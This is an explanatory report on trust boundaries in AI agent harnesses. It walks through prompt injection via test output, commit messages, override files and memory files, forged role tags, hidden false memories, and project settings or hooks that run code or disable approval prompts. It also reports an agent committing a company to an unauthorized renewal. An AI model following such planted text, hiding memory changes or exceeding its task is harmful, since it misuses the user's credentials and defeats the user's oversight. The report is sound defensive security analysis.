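# Trust boundaries inside AI agent harnesses: how the software around a model creates security weaknesses

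## What an agent harness is and where its trust boundaries lie

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model itself produces only text. Engineers call the software the harness. It prepares what the model reads, checks each reply for a request to use a tool, runs that tool and returns the result to the model. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are harnesses built mainly for programming. Cursor is a code editor with a harness inside it, and OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can search public collections for new skills and install them. In its glossary, Anthropic calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it.

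The harness also enforces permissions. It usually runs under the user's own account, with access to the user's files and credentials, yet it handles material from people the user has never met, such as web pages, code from other contributors, and add-ons from public registries. A trust boundary is a point where data or a request passes between components that deserve different levels of trust. Harnesses have many of these boundaries but do not automatically protect any of them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that isolation depends on the environment the harness runs in and the controls around it.

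### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in an open-source repository that accepts contributions from strangers. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the context includes in Codex: instructions that ship with the program, descriptions of the available tools, a message about file and network limits, the user's standing instructions from several sources, the current directory and, at the end, the developer's request. The request is a small part of what the model reads.

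The model then returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as read a file or run a command. The harness checks the call against its rules, runs it, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses this same task as its example. The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. A longer job can take hundreds of tool calls.

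Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, write the loop as two equations:

*T*ᵢ = *M*(*C*ᵢ; 𝒯)

*C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ ∪ exec(*T*ᵢ; *E*)

Here *C*ᵢ is the context at round *i*, *M* the model, 𝒯 the set of available tools, *T*ᵢ the tool calls the model chooses and *E* the environment in which the harness executes them. The second equation matters most for security, because it only adds to the context. A line that the test suite printed in round two is still in the context in round forty, when the model chooses which file to edit. Harnesses shorten long conversations by replacing them with a summary, but the summary is based on the same text.

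### Seven crossings in one repair

The repair of one test takes data or requests across a trust boundary at seven points.

1. Files to context. Whatever the agent reads in the repository, and whatever the tests print, becomes text in front of the model. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe a test fixture, planted by a contributor, that prints an official-looking notice: a signing key has changed, and the copy in the source code needs replacing. The new key belongs to the attacker. The agent has no dependable way to tell this notice from a real one.

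2. Project settings to harness. Some files in a repository configure the harness itself, for instance by allowing certain commands or naming programs to start. The reader here is ordinary software, so a stranger's file can change what the harness does without persuading the model of anything.

3. Extension to harness. The developer may have added a skill (a folder of instructions for one kind of task), an MCP server (a program that offers tools or data through the Model Context Protocol), a hook (a command the harness calls at a set moment) or a plugin that packages several of these. The author of the extension supplies text for the model and often code for the machine.

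4. Model output to command. The model proposes a shell command as a string of characters. The harness has to work out what the shell will do with that string, and any check it makes is only as good as that reading. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, makes exact reading of commands a requirement and reports that Crewroom, Joshi's own harness, does not yet meet it.

5. Request to approval. Permission rules, which are stored patterns that allow, ask about or deny matching calls, settle some requests. Others go to the developer or to an automatic reviewer. Claude Code has a mode that asks before every file edit and shell command, and another in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background; recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in the second.

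6. Sandbox to host. A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on the files, network addresses and services a process can reach. It matters even for a command that looks harmless, because tests are programs: as Bouras and colleagues point out, a standard Python test runner imports the project's own modules, so running the suite runs the stranger's code. Coverage can also be partial. In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox applies to the built-in shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce limits of their own.

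7. Agent to outside services. To deliver the fix, the agent may push a branch or open a pull request using the developer's credentials. The hosting service sees a valid credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces a similar path through an invoice system and finds the same blind spot at its end, where the last service can authenticate the caller but cannot tell that text in a message caused the request.

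Other writers divide the boundaries differently, and the number is partly a matter of taste. Joshi, drawing on his experience of building one harness and testing ten others by hand, counts six, including text from other agents and anything that starts work when nobody is watching. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) counts seven, including the user's own ambiguous wording and the memory that an agent carries into later sessions. More usefully, it also observes that a single attack may cross several boundaries in sequence. In an attack using CurXecute, a flaw in Cursor, injected text led the agent to create an MCP configuration, which let the attacker run code on the machine.

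### Prompt injection, ambient authority and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material the agent reads and that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The name dates from 2022 and recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison misleads people. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Vendors assign ranked roles to messages and train models to respect the ranking, which makes attacks harder but doesn't create the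 boundary that a database has.

Planted text also doesn't need to look like an order. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective attacks to social engineering, in which attackers deceive employees with plausible stories. One email from 2025 posed as a follow-up about a company restructuring. It said the recipient's assistant had full authorization to retrieve and process employee profiles from approved sources, and told the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests. The false notice about the signing key is a similar deception, and a filter that looks for suspicious phrases would find little in either message.

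Planted text does damage through the permissions of the program that acts on it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". On Unix, for example, a program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the operating system checks which account the program runs under. A coding agent gets its authority the same way. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in the terminal can run any command the developer could. When the agent overwrites the signing key, the operating system allows it because the agent is running under the developer's account and the file belongs to the developer. The developer asked only for a working test, but no component has recorded that limit in a form the operating system could enforce.

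A confused deputy is a program with legitimate power that someone else leads it into misusing. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had a license to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing information was lost.

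Every part of that system had followed its rules. Hardy rejects having the compiler check the file name, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. He argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own license and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. His remedy is the capability, a specific and bounded permission that both names a resource and authorizes its use.

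Agents closely parallel Hardy's compiler. Bouras and colleagues observe that the harness has the user's privileges while the model picks the names of the resources on which those privileges act. But the agent's case is harder because the agent loses the difference between its purposes earlier. In Hardy's compiler, one part of the code wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, and only the request to the operating system lost the difference. An agent loses it inside the context, where the developer's request and the stranger's notice are both text that influences the next token. Asking the model to declare whose wishes a tool call serves would not help much, because the planted text can influence that answer too. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, since no fix is likely to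 remove them.

The harness should therefore treat the model's output as an untrusted request once the model has read untrusted text. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) puts the harness and its tools inside the trusted part of the system and the model outside, as "an untrusted parser and planner". Joshi draws the same line and calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". Even a careful model can send a harmful request after reading a convincing lie. The call to edit the key file looks the same whether a real rotation notice, a forged one or the model's own reasoning produced it, so the harness has to compare the call with something the planted text could not have altered, such as permissions fixed before the agent opened the repository.

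### Three sources of trouble

Li and colleagues, who studied 12 widely used harnesses, distinguish two kinds of attacker. The first controls outside content, such as a web page, a document or a comment on a bug report. This attacker cannot change the harness or its tools, and can only act through what the model reads. The second writes a component that the user installs, such as a skill, a plugin or an MCP server. An installed component can also contain misleading text, but if it includes code that runs on the user's machine, the attacker doesn't need to deceive the model.

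A stranger who can edit the repository is hard to classify. Li and colleagues list code repositories among the components, but a misleading comment in a source file is content. A settings file that starts a program is closer to an installed component, though the developer may think of the whole repository as data to work on. Several weaknesses in real products come from that difference in view.

The remaining problems can arise without an attacker. In a March 2026 post, engineers at Anthropic named four causes of dangerous actions by agents: overeager behavior, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. At the time, they did not see misaligned models in practice. Their examples of honest mistakes include an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test resource, or someone else's branch for its own. Either could easily happen while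 an agent is fixing a test. OpenAI's guide for security managers describes a subtler case, in which an agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. Each component may permit the payment because the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, even though nobody authorized the agent to commit the company to a contract.

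Defenses aimed at one source can miss the others. A detector for planted instructions has nothing to detect in the invoice case, and vetting plugins doesn't stop a forged notice in test output. Limiting the action itself covers more of these cases, at least where the action passes through the harness. Anthropic's engineers therefore call for blocking the action whichever of the four causes is behind it, and *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) treats the agent as untrusted whether a bad call stems from an attack, a model failure or "ordinary task pursuit".

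### Persuading the model and letting the persuasion take effect

An injection does harm only if the model follows the planted text and the surrounding system lets the resulting call through. OpenAI's guide distinguishes the attempted action from the completed impact. In its example, a developer asks for a bug fix, and text in the repository tells the agent to install an unapproved dependency and switch off a security test. If the repository's own policies reject both changes, and the agent can propose a fix but not merge it, the agent wastes time but production is unharmed. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) says that the same injection may achieve little against a tightly sandboxed agent with few tools, but may expose private data when the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

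Developers have made progress against attacks that try to persuade the model. Bouras and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attacks on commercial coding editors succeeded up to 84% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Against Opus 5, they succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. These tests differ too much to show a single trend, but the newer success rates are low enough to raise the question of whether better models will make the harness's checks unnecessary.

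They probably will not. An attacker who plants text in a popular repository gets far more than 15 attempts, and two percent of a large number of sessions is still many sessions. More importantly, the figures measure only the first of the two steps, for only one of the three sources of trouble. An agent that resists planted text may still fail to recognize the limits of its task. Its resistance also does not stop a malicious plugin from running its own code, or the harness from applying a settings file before it calls the model.

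## How outside text gains the standing of an instruction

How readily a model follows planted text depends partly on where the harness puts it. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two agents running the same model received the same harmful request, with only its label changed. The first, a coding agent, found the request in a repository file, recognized the danger and refused. The harness then passed the request to the second agent as a message from the user, and that agent carried it out, though nobody had approved it.

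### Message roles and why models rank them

A harness sends the context to the model as a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's older chat interface has five roles: system for the provider's rules, developer for the application builder's instructions, user for the person's request, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for the output of a tool call. Anthropic and Google offer fewer roles and put tool results in specially marked blocks, but both separate system instructions, the user's words and tool output.

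Messages can disagree, so developers train models to prefer the higher role. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training study from OpenAI, write the policy as an operation on sets. Let *B*₀ be all possible replies and *A*ᵢ the replies that the *i*-th role accepts, counting down from system through developer and user to tool. Then:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *A*ᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets

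*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, otherwise

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply satisfies both, and the model should ignore the user's request. If the user asks for a short answer, there is no conflict, and the model should comply. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts while a second model kept writing new attacks against it. Its robustness against human attackers who adapted to its defenses rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. It also became slightly worse as a chat assistant, with its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, falling from 71% to 66%.

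The formula leaves a gap because it lets an instruction in a tool message stand if it doesn't conflict with a higher-priority instruction. The forged notice about a signing key, in the test repair described earlier, contradicts nothing the developer said. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of models under conflicting instructions, likewise treats prompt injection as a failure of the ranking when the resulting behavior conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. OpenAI's published rules for its models narrow the gap by giving tool output no authority by default. Both the ranking and this rule depend on the harness assigning each piece of text the role that fits its origin.

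### What a harness loads, and in which role

In the test repair example, the developer typed only one sentence of the model's context. Li and colleagues examined where the rest of the context comes from in 12 harnesses, and in each they confirmed between 15 and 41 sources that could carry text chosen by someone else.

Agent harnesses load many pieces of outside text at launch, before the user has asked for anything. After the built-in system prompt come memory files, which hold standing instructions or notes from earlier sessions under names such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. Claude Code and Codex look for these files in the current directory and the directories above it, up to the project root. Gemini CLI also searches subfolders, so it can pick up a file buried in old build output. Skills are loaded at launch as names and short descriptions, and their full text is added only when the agent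 uses them. Some harnesses also include information about the project. Claude Code runs Git and includes the five latest commit messages, while Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline list the names of files and folders. Whoever created a file chose its name, so even a file name can carry a message to the model, though few developers would think of it that way.

Other text arrives while the agent works. When Claude Code accesses a file, it loads any CLAUDE.md in the same folder. Cline rereads its memory files before every call to the model. Several harnesses watch their skill folders and load whatever appears in them, so an agent can change its own instructions mid-session by writing a file there. Tool results also arrive while the agent works, and they are the only text that harnesses consistently treat as coming from outside.

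The same kind of file can rank very differently across products. The table follows Li and colleagues, who tested versions from the first half of 2026.

| Harness | Project instruction file | Skill descriptions | Confirmed sources in the highest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | user | user | 11 of 15 |
| Codex | user | developer | 12 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | system or user | system | 17 of 27 |
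| Cline | system | system | 9 of 22 |
| OpenClaw | system | system | 33 of 41 |

An AGENTS.md file from a stranger's repository has the same rank as the developer's own request in Codex and as the vendor's rules in Cline. Claude Code handles project files cautiously but puts Git history in the system role, so a contributor's commit message outranks the user's own request. Across all 12 harnesses, 183 of the 282 confirmed sources enter in the highest role and only 30 in the tool role. These choices look more like the result of many separate decisions about what would help the model do its work than like a security policy.

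### Content, role and scope

Li and colleagues describe each source as a triple, *S* = (*s*, *ρ*, *σ*), where *s* is the content, *ρ* is the role in which it enters the context, and *σ* is its scope, meaning where and for how long the harness will use it. Text with session scope lasts until the agent restarts, text with project scope returns whenever the agent works in that project, and text with the widest scope applies in every project the person opens. The paper calls the widest scope "user", which is also the name of a role, so this report uses "account" instead.

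The first kind of escalation moves text to a higher role. Suppose a contributor opens a pull request with harmless code and hides planted text in a commit message. If the maintainer's agent read the Git log with a tool, the text would arrive as tool output. Claude Code instead collected recent commit messages by itself at launch:

(commit message, tool, session) → (commit message, system, session)

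The text affects the review whether or not the maintainer accepts the code. Even a careful maintainer might miss it, because GitHub's default view cuts off a long commit subject.

The second kind moves text to a wider scope. In one test, a user explored an unfamiliar repository with Gemini CLI inside a sandbox. A memory file deep in the folder tree told the model to save a rule with the harness's own memory tool. That tool was not subject to the sandbox, and it wrote to the file that Gemini CLI loads for every project:

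(false rule, system, project) → (false rule, system, account)

The repository's rule would then remain in every later session, even if the user deleted the repository. A single write can also raise both values, such as when text on a web page leads the agent to save a line in a project memory file. The line starts as (text, tool, session) and, in a harness like Cline, returns as (text, system, project).

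He and colleagues found that outside text can gain the standing of an instruction without a memory file. Harnesses often rebuild the context, for example to give a subagent its task, resume a long-running goal or start a scheduled job. In the six coding harnesses they tested, this step could turn text from a tool result into a user message without recording where it came from. Labeling the text as a user message can also mislead an automatic reviewer that checks the conversation for signs of the user's approval.

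### Testing the routes

Li and colleagues list 16 routes by which text can gain rank or reach. Seven concern where a harness looks for text, two the tags it puts around text, and seven its rules for choosing, replacing and refreshing sources. Under one harmless-looking rule of the last kind, Codex ignores a project's AGENTS.md if the same folder contains a file with a particular override name. In one test, a maintainer had set Codex to review pull requests automatically, and a contributor's pull request included such an override file. The file narrowed the review, and Codex approved code that let outsiders run commands on the server. When the researchers submitted the same code without the override, Codex caught the flaw and asked for changes.

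To search for such routes systematically, the researchers built a tool called CORA. It first has a language model read a harness's source code and list possible sources, 463 in all. It then places a random string in each source, runs the harness and checks whether the string appears in the request sent to the model, and in which role. It launches the harness twice in one project and once in another to see whether the string carries over between launches and projects. These tests confirmed 282 sources. The tool discarded most of the others because an outsider couldn't put free text in them. To check the first step, the researchers spent 40 hours going through Codex and Gemini CLI by hand. CORA had found 66 of the 72 sources they identified, with one false alarm.

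Finding a random string in the context shows only that text can get in, which isn't enough to support the paper's claim that all 282 sources are vulnerable. Some of them hold the lowest role, where outside text belongs. In a more informative second test, CORA paired lower-ranked sources with higher-ranked ones, which gave 1,761 possible paths, and ran each path in two rounds. In the first round, the lower-ranked source contained an instruction to copy text into the higher-ranked one. CORA then deleted the original and gave the agent an unrelated task to see whether the copied text would load and whether the model would act on it. With GPT-5.5, the text loaded on 1,315 paths and changed the agent's behavior on 1,034, or 59% of all paths. The results were almost the same with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

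CORA's test instructions were harmless, such as adding a tag to the reply, so a model had little reason to refuse them. A real attacker would want something worse and would meet more resistance. But CORA used one simple template for its instructions, and a skilled attacker could adapt the wording to each path. The choice of model mattered more in some products than the overall figures suggest. In Claude Code, 49 of 51 paths worked with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 31 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

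Li and colleagues reported the attacks to all 12 vendors or maintainers. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released new versions to reduce the threats. The paper doesn't list a comparable release for Claude Code.

### Why tags do not separate data from instructions

Most harnesses also label text inside a message. For example, they put a skill's description between an opening and a closing tag. The provider's software adds the role markers, but these inner tags are ordinary characters that anyone can type. A skill author can include a closing tag in the description, and the text after it will appear to come from the harness.

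Tags can fail in the other direction too. To work with many different models, Cline asks the model to write its tool calls between tags and then searches the reply for them. Li and colleagues had a user ask Cline to check a bug report and to flag any planted instructions instead of following them. The model recognized the attack and quoted it to the user, but Cline's parser mistook the quoted text for a tool call. Cline then wrote the attacker's files, including a memory file that would load in the system role at the next launch. Better training against injection would not have helped, because the model made no mistake and the failure was in Cline, which did not distinguish a quotation from a request.

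Programmers can stop forged tags from working by escaping the special characters in outside text, as websites do, or by carrying tool calls in a separate field of the model's reply. These fixes ensure that the harness's software reads the boundary correctly, but the model also has to follow it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models often don't, even when the role markers are genuine.

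Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four open models. For the training data, they wrapped identical web text in different role markers, so the classifiers could learn only how the markers affect the activations. They then applied the classifiers to real conversations. Text written in the style of a user but marked as tool output still registered as user text, with an average probability between 76% and 88%. In one model, style almost completely overrode the markers. Passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% with user markers.

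This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers took one request to upload a private file, hid it in web pages using 212 different framings, and ran 1,000 attempts. The agent complied 2% of the time when the request registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. Stating that the text came from the user was among the most effective ways to make it register as user text. The probed models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may keep roles apart better. But the result explains why an "untrusted data" tag offers limited protection. The tag is itself text about where other text came from, and an attacker can write such text too.

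### Memory makes one success last

If an agent has no memory, an injection can do harm only until the session ends. OpenClaw keeps its personality, instructions, notes about the user and general memory in text files, which the agent can edit as it works. Text it reads in one session can therefore change the files that shape its context in later sessions. In a case study in *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), an attacker got one invented rule into memory, and the rule kept affecting the agent's answers after the attacker had left the conversation. *Hidden in Memory* examines false memories that are planted through documents, web pages or repositories and can lie dormant before resurfacing in several later conversations. By then, the user is unlikely to connect the odd behavior with its source.

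Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the whole sequence in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They sent one malicious email to an inbox that also held ordinary mail, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and behaved differently in a later session because of it. With GPT-5.4 as the model, 49 of 56 attacks met all three conditions when the agent checked mail in the background on a schedule while the user was away, which is the 87.5% success rate reported for OpenClaw. The rate was 75.0% when the user was present and had asked for the mail check.

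Zhang and colleagues used a capable attacker, a model trained to write the emails by practicing on a local imitation of the agent. Five simpler attacks written by hand never succeeded against GPT-5.4. The test began with the email already in the inbox, so a spam filter could not remove it, but a detector that inspected the emails missed 92% of them. The same method succeeded 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

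Other studies of OpenClaw report quite different rates because they count different things. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) also reports a figure of 87.5%, but it is the lowest rate among four models at which the agent accepted a false entry into its stored knowledge, before any test of what the entry would do. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) used other attacks and found an average success rate of 34.25%. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) poisoned OpenClaw's files one kind at a time and found that the rate varied by model and file. Attacks on SOUL.md, which defines the agent's character, succeeded in 57% to 87% of cases, and with all four models they worked at least slightly more often than attacks on the general memory file. Each figure rests on only 30 cases, but there is no sign that SOUL.md, the more powerful file, was better protected.

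Repairing an agent's poisoned memory is harder than deleting a file. *MemSecBench* (2026) counts a repair as successful only if the false memory is gone or harmless and every legitimate memory the user needs remains. *Taming OpenClaw* suggests restoring an earlier checkpoint, which removes the false memory along with everything useful the agent has learned since.

### What the remedies would cost

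The simplest remedy is to load less text automatically, because a source that the harness never reads can't mislead the model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* offers some support for this. In the set-up it tested, OpenClaw retrieved memories only when the agent called a search tool, while Hermes, another personal agent, retrieved them automatically. Once a false memory was in place, it influenced a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. The two products differ in other ways, so automatic retrieval may not explain the whole gap. Loading less is also less convenient. An agent that doesn't load the project's instruction file has to find out how to run the tests, or the user has to explain it every time. Some restrictions cause little inconvenience, though. An automatic reviewer could take its instructions only from the branch that the maintainers have already approved,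 and a contributor's improvements to those instructions would wait until the maintainers accept them. Li and colleagues also ask vendors to publish a list of every source a harness loads, with its role and scope. The list would not block an attack, but it would let users see what they are exposed to.

Vendors could also give repository text a lower role. Cline and OpenClaw clearly should, since nothing in a stranger's project deserves the rank of the vendor's own rules. How much this helps depends on whether the model respects roles. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this on 14 open-weight models by sending identical instructions in different roles and positions and recording which one the model followed. In the two Qwen families, a policy in the opening system message lost most of its conflicts with later messages. OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed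 the policy when they acted at all. But when the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the policy 6 to 49 percentage points less often in a real system or developer role than in a labeled user message at the same position. The conflicts were harmless, over matters such as how to write field names, and the test did not include the strongest commercial models. Still, a harness that lets users choose their own model can't rely on that model to respect roles.

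When a model respects the lower role given to a project's instructions, the project's legitimate rules lose authority along with the planted ones. A maintainer who has written "never edit this folder" in AGENTS.md wants the agent to obey, but if the rule arrives as tool output, a well-trained model should treat it as information. The harness could ask the user once whether to trust a project's instructions and raise their role only after a yes, but the next update to the repository may change the text the user approved.

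A harness could go further by recording the provenance of each piece of text and keeping that record when it writes a summary, briefs a subagent or saves a memory. Text derived from several sources would get the rank of the least trusted one. This would repair the loss that He and colleagues describe, provided the record stays outside the context, where planted text can't alter it. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so after one visit to a web page, a strict harness would have to treat all the agent's later notes as untrusted, including the ones worth keeping. Somebody would then have to decide which notes to promote to a higher rank. *ZoneClaw* (2026), a defense that divides the memory of OpenClaw-style agents into zones, includes a protocol for this. In one of its case studies, an ordinary task failed when the planning part of the agent handed work to the part that carries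 it out.

The last remedy is for the harness to ask the user before the agent changes its memory. A test by Zhang and colleagues shows why the agent's own report is not enough. They added a sentence to the user's request telling the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw, complete success fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, mostly because the agent now revealed the attack. Yet it still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and in 48.2% the memory affected a later session, so the report would not have protected a user who only skimmed it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23.2% of the attacks remained hidden and effective even though the user had asked directly. A confirmation step would have to block the write until the user approved it, and show the exact text and its source.

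Requiring users to confirm new memories would interfere most with background work, a large part of a personal agent's appeal. The agent could queue proposed memories until the user returns, but it would have to work without them in the meantime, and people are tempted to approve everything in a long queue. Confirmation also works best against strange entries, but a false preference or an altered fact can look just like something the user mentioned a month ago.

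## Project files that configure the harness or start programs

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md has an effect only if the model follows it. A repository can also contain settings that the harness applies without involving the model. Teams use these settings to give every developer who clones a project the same tools and automatic checks. But anyone who can change the repository can also change how the harness behaves on other people's machines.

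The settings that matter most are hooks, MCP server definitions, environment variables and permission rules. A server definition gives either the web address of a remote service or the name of a program that the harness starts on the developer's machine. Environment variables are named values that programs look up as they run, for example to find other programs or determine which server to contact. A project's permission rules can approve tool calls in advance.

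These files are closer to programs than to documents. Opening a project in the harness can run whatever its start-up hook names, with the developer's access to files and credentials. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) observe in *Caught in the Hook*, a report from the security company Check Point, that developers see such files as metadata and review them less strictly than code. Attackers already exploit these files. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites three malicious software packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran each time someone reopened an affected project.

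### Acting before the user answers

When a harness opens an unfamiliar project, it should read the settings, ask whether the user trusts the folder, and only then act on the settings. It has to read them before asking so that it can tell the user what they would do. A security weakness arises when a setting takes effect before the user answers.

Donenfeld and Vanunu reported three flaws in Claude Code during 2025. The first was in the wording of a dialog, which warned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". This suggested that it would ask again first, but when the researchers accepted, a hook from the repository ran immediately. Anthropic responded in August with a clearer dialog warning that the project's MCP settings could run commands.

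The researchers then looked for a way to run a command with no consent at all. Claude Code let a project's settings approve the project's own MCP servers, and it started those servers without waiting for the user to answer the dialog about the folder. In the test, a calculator standing in for the attacker's program opened on top of the unanswered dialog. A real attacker could have run any program that the developer could run. The flaw, which affected versions before 1.0.111, was given the public identifier CVE-2025-59536. Its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), lists a severity of 8.7 out of 10, or high. Anthropic fixed the flaw 19 days after the report by making project servers wait for the user's approval, whatever the repository's settings contain.

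CVE-2026-21852 let an attacker steal a user's API key, the secret that identifies the paying account, without running a program on the victim's machine. A repository could change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model, so that they went to the attacker's server. Each request included the key, and versions before 2.0.65 began sending requests before the user had answered the dialog. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852* lists a severity of 5.3, or medium, but Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key could open files that a whole team had stored in a shared workspace, including some that the service was supposed to keep from being downloaded. Anthropic's fix, two months after the report, holds back all network requests until the user has accepted the dialog.

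Other flaws in the same start-up sequence suggest that it is hard to get right. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), Claude Code versions before 1.0.39 could run a project's plugins for Yarn, a package manager, before the user accepted the dialog. NVD's *CVE-2026-33068* describes a later flaw, in which versions before 2.1.53 read the permission mode from the repository's settings before deciding whether to show the dialog. A repository that chose the most permissive mode could therefore make Claude Code skip the dialog.

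### The gap between a check and an action

These flaws are a type of what security engineers call "time of check to time of use", a gap between a check and the action that relies on it. Usually, a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. But in CVE-2025-59536, the action ran before the check. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) treats this as the same kind of race condition.

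In a textbook case from 2025, Cursor tied a user's approval of an MCP server to the server's name and ignored its contents, according to the security company Tenable. A contributor could add a harmless server, wait for colleagues to approve it, and later change the program it ran. Cursor released a fix within 13 days.

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI remember trust by folder, so an approval can still apply months later, after the files have changed. If a developer trusts a project in January and an attacker takes over a colleague's account in July, the attacker can change one server definition. When the developer downloads the latest code, the harness starts the new program without asking. Mindgard reported this to the three vendors in February 2026, and all of them declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Anthropic held that trusting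 a workspace includes trusting its future contents, and that teams should catch bad changes in code review. This is difficult for reviewers, who may have to notice one altered word in a pull request with forty files.

### When the agent can write its own settings

An agent that can edit project files may also be able to edit the harness's settings. An attacker can then plant text that persuades the model to make one small edit, after which ordinary software carries out the remaining steps of the attack.

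CurXecute, the Cursor attack mentioned earlier, worked this way. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), Cursor required the user's approval before the agent edited an existing hidden settings file, but not before it created a new one. If a project had no MCP settings yet, injected text could lead the agent to create them, and Cursor would run the program they named. SecurityWeek reported that a suggested change to these settings took effect before the user accepted it, so reviewing the agent's suggestions would not have helped. The flaw affected versions below 1.3.9. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as high (8.5) in *CVE-2025-54135* (2025).

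CVE-2025-53773 let an attacker turn off GitHub Copilot's approval prompts. Copilot could save changes to files in the workspace without asking, and one of those files could contain a setting that disabled every confirmation. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post by one of the researchers who found the flaw, shows planted text leading Copilot to change this setting and then run the attacker's command. Rashidi lists the severity as 7.8. Microsoft released a fix in August 2025, and neither this attack nor CurXecute works against current versions.

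The same design fault kept appearing elsewhere. In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that injected text could lead the agents in Cursor, Roo Code, Zed, Claude Code and Copilot to change an editor setting and so run an attacker's program. Anthropic addressed the problem in Claude Code with a security warning. Copilot had a second flaw, CVE-2025-64660, involving workspace configuration files, so fixing the file named in one report evidently did not protect the others.

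Embrace The Red warned in 2025 that agents sharing a project could rewrite each other's settings. CVE-2026-48124 is a similar flaw in Cursor, which can read hook settings written in Claude Code's format. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that Cursor's agent could write a file of these settings from inside its sandbox, because it was allowed to write files in the project. When the agent finished its turn, another part of Cursor read the file and ran the hook outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. A malicious repository could also supply the hook. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) lists a severity of 8.5, and Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0.

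Cohen thinks compatibility features make this mistake more likely because designers concentrate on their own product's settings folder and treat the other format as a harmless technical detail. Programs outside the harness can create the same problem. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records that, before version 2.5, Cursor's agent could write settings that made Git run commands outside the sandbox.

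### What a user can know when answering

Even when the harness waits for the user's answer, the user may have little information to base it on. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, compares the trust dialogs of four command-line agents. All four preselect the accepting answer and start the project's MCP servers once the user accepts. Gemini CLI lists the servers by name, Cursor warns about MCP servers without listing them, and Claude Code and Copilot don't mention them.

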